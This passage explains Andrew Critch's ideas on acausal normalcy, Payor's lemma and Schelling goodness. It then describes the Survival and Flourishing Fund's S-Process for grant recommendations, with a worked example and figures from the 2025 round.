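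In many accounts of trade between distant civilisations, each civilisation simulates the other. Critch would instead use self-validating arguments, built with his bounded Löb theorem or Payor's lemma. He also argues that trading with one distant partner at a time is inefficient. A civilisation could instead consider what a great many others would value, and be rewarded by all of them at once. These civilisations could also agree on rules and refuse to trade with anyone who breaks them, which would make them more like a society than a market.

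Payor's lemma also models how such a society might settle on a norm. In the lemma's premise, □(□x → x) → x, Critch reads the box loosely, as careful reflection that "checks out", and lets x stand for following some norm. The premise then describes people who reflect on a policy of following the norm whenever reflection supports doing so, and who follow the norm if that policy checks out. By the lemma, these people do end up following the norm, even though the process sounds as if it could go on forever. Critch thinks moral philosophers have been doing something roughly like this for a long time.

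The lemma doesn't determine which norm they will settle on. The same proof works if x is "copy this season's fashions", and Löbian reasoning also leads two CUPODs to defect against each other. So Critch needs a separate argument for boundaries. He argues that moral beings can't exist or function without them, which makes it easy for very different beings to agree to respect them. He contrasts "You should get my consent before entering my home" with a norm about following fashion. Most people feel that the first matters more, and Critch thinks this is because it concerns a boundary, though he leaves the full defence for another time. Similarly, he suggests that aliens should get our consent in some way before visiting Earth.

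A reviewer of the post agreed that abstract reasoning is more practical than simulation and that it helps to think about many civilisations at once. But the reviewer doubted that we can guess what those civilisations would agree on, since most of them might, for example, hate logarithmic spirals for reasons we know nothing about. The reviewer added that a very powerful civilisation may have little to fear from others and so less reason to be nice to them. It might consider humans too primitive to matter, or decide that our treatment of animals already makes us defectors.

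The reviewer was also "very much unconvinced" by the use of Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma, partly because searching for proofs takes too much computing power and because nobody knows how to extend the results far beyond simple programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The first objection is somewhat weaker now that AI systems can prove how short programs will play. The second is still a serious problem, because a civilisation is very different from a short program and nobody can read a distant civilisation's code.

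*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) describes another way for strangers to converge. The essay builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. For example, if you have to meet someone in Paris tomorrow and the two of you can't communicate, you will probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon.

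The essay argues that such guesses become safer as more people take part. Suppose six in ten people would choose the tower and the rest the Louvre. The tower has about a 75% chance of being the majority's choice in a random group of 11, and about 98% in a group of 101. People who are more confident are more willing to walk across the city, and knowing this makes everyone else more confident.

The essay applies the same reasoning to morality. Suppose all kinds of civilisations are asked whether lying is good or bad, and each knows that the others are trying to give the most common answer. An act is "Schelling-good" if they would converge on "good". The essay distinguishes this prediction about their answers from the claim that the act really is good. Unlike Payor's lemma, focal points can therefore help select a norm, but only if the civilisations have enough in common to find the same answer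 obvious.

Critch doesn't expect any of this to make AI safe. People often ignore norms they know well, and he strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and obey the norms he has in mind. He mainly hopes that thinking about them will make people a little kinder to one another.

### Sharing decisions about one donor's money

Critch has also designed a working procedure for dividing decisions, on a much smaller scale. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses it to advise Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, on which grants to make. The fund calls it the "S-Process", short for "Simulation Process", because the software works out where the money would go if Tallinn delegated different amounts to different people, though it doesn't simulate anyone's source code.

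Recommenders evaluate the applications. For each applicant, a recommender specifies how valuable each additional dollar would be, from the first dollar to the point at which more money would no longer help. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their numbers. Tallinn likewise specifies how valuable it would be to let each recommender direct another dollar.

A simplified example has two recommenders, Rosa and Sam, and three applicants. Each number is the value a recommender places on an applicant's first, second or third $10,000.

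| | Laboratory | School | Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rosa** | 10, 6, 2 | 7, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Sam** | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 2, 0 | 9, 5, 1 |

The funder has $50,000. He rates the value of letting Rosa direct a first, second, third and fourth $10,000 at 10, 8, 6 and 4, and of letting Sam do so at 9, 5, 3 and 1. The $50,000 covers the five highest ratings, which are 10, 9, 8, 6 and 5, so Rosa directs $30,000 and Sam directs $20,000. Rosa gives her first and third $10,000 to the laboratory and her second to the school. Sam gives both of his to the journal. The laboratory and the journal end up with $20,000 each, and the school gets $10,000.

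The journal does well even though Rosa thinks it is worthless. Under this procedure, an applicant needs only one enthusiastic supporter with money to direct, not a majority. This protects unusual projects, but one recommender's mistake can be expensive.

The fund now balances this with a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", an imaginary recommender that uses the average of everyone's numbers, weighted to give each person equal influence. If it directs another $10,000 in the example, the money goes to the school, which both recommenders like somewhat. The school's second $10,000 has an average value of 2.5, compared with 1 for the laboratory's third and 0.5 for the journal's third.

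The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows both effects. Several people recommended MIRI, Critch's former employer, but three of the twelve recommenders accounted for $1.561 million of its $1.607 million. FAR AI, a research organisation, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the synthetic recommender.

The twelve recommenders worked in three tracks, with six in the Main Track, three in the Fairness Track and three in the Freedom Track.

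| Source of the recommendation | Expected in 2025 | Recommended in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Fairness Track | $2–4 million | $1.8 million |
| Freedom Track | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | No separate estimate | $3.58 million |

The total was $34.33 million, well above the expected $10–20 million. About $9.7 million of this was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also contribute. The fund introduced these pledges partly to make the organisations less dependent on a single source of money. For the same reason, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants that other donors could make.

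For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the three tracks and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. It estimated that all the rounds would distribute $20–40 million in total. To be sure of consideration, an applicant must first win a smaller "Speculation Grant" from one of a group of people chosen by Tallinn or an adviser to the fund.

The procedure divides judgment much more than power. Tallinn decides how far to trust each recommender, and in 2025 he could also adjust the final amounts. In Critch's 2017 work, several principals share one AI system, while here one principal consults several people and can overrule them all, so they have real influence only as long as he wants them to.

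The fund's announcements don't connect the procedure with open-source game theory. However, its 2025 grant recommendations include $202,000 for open-source game theory research led by James Payor, who discovered the lemma that Critch uses in *Acausal normalcy*.
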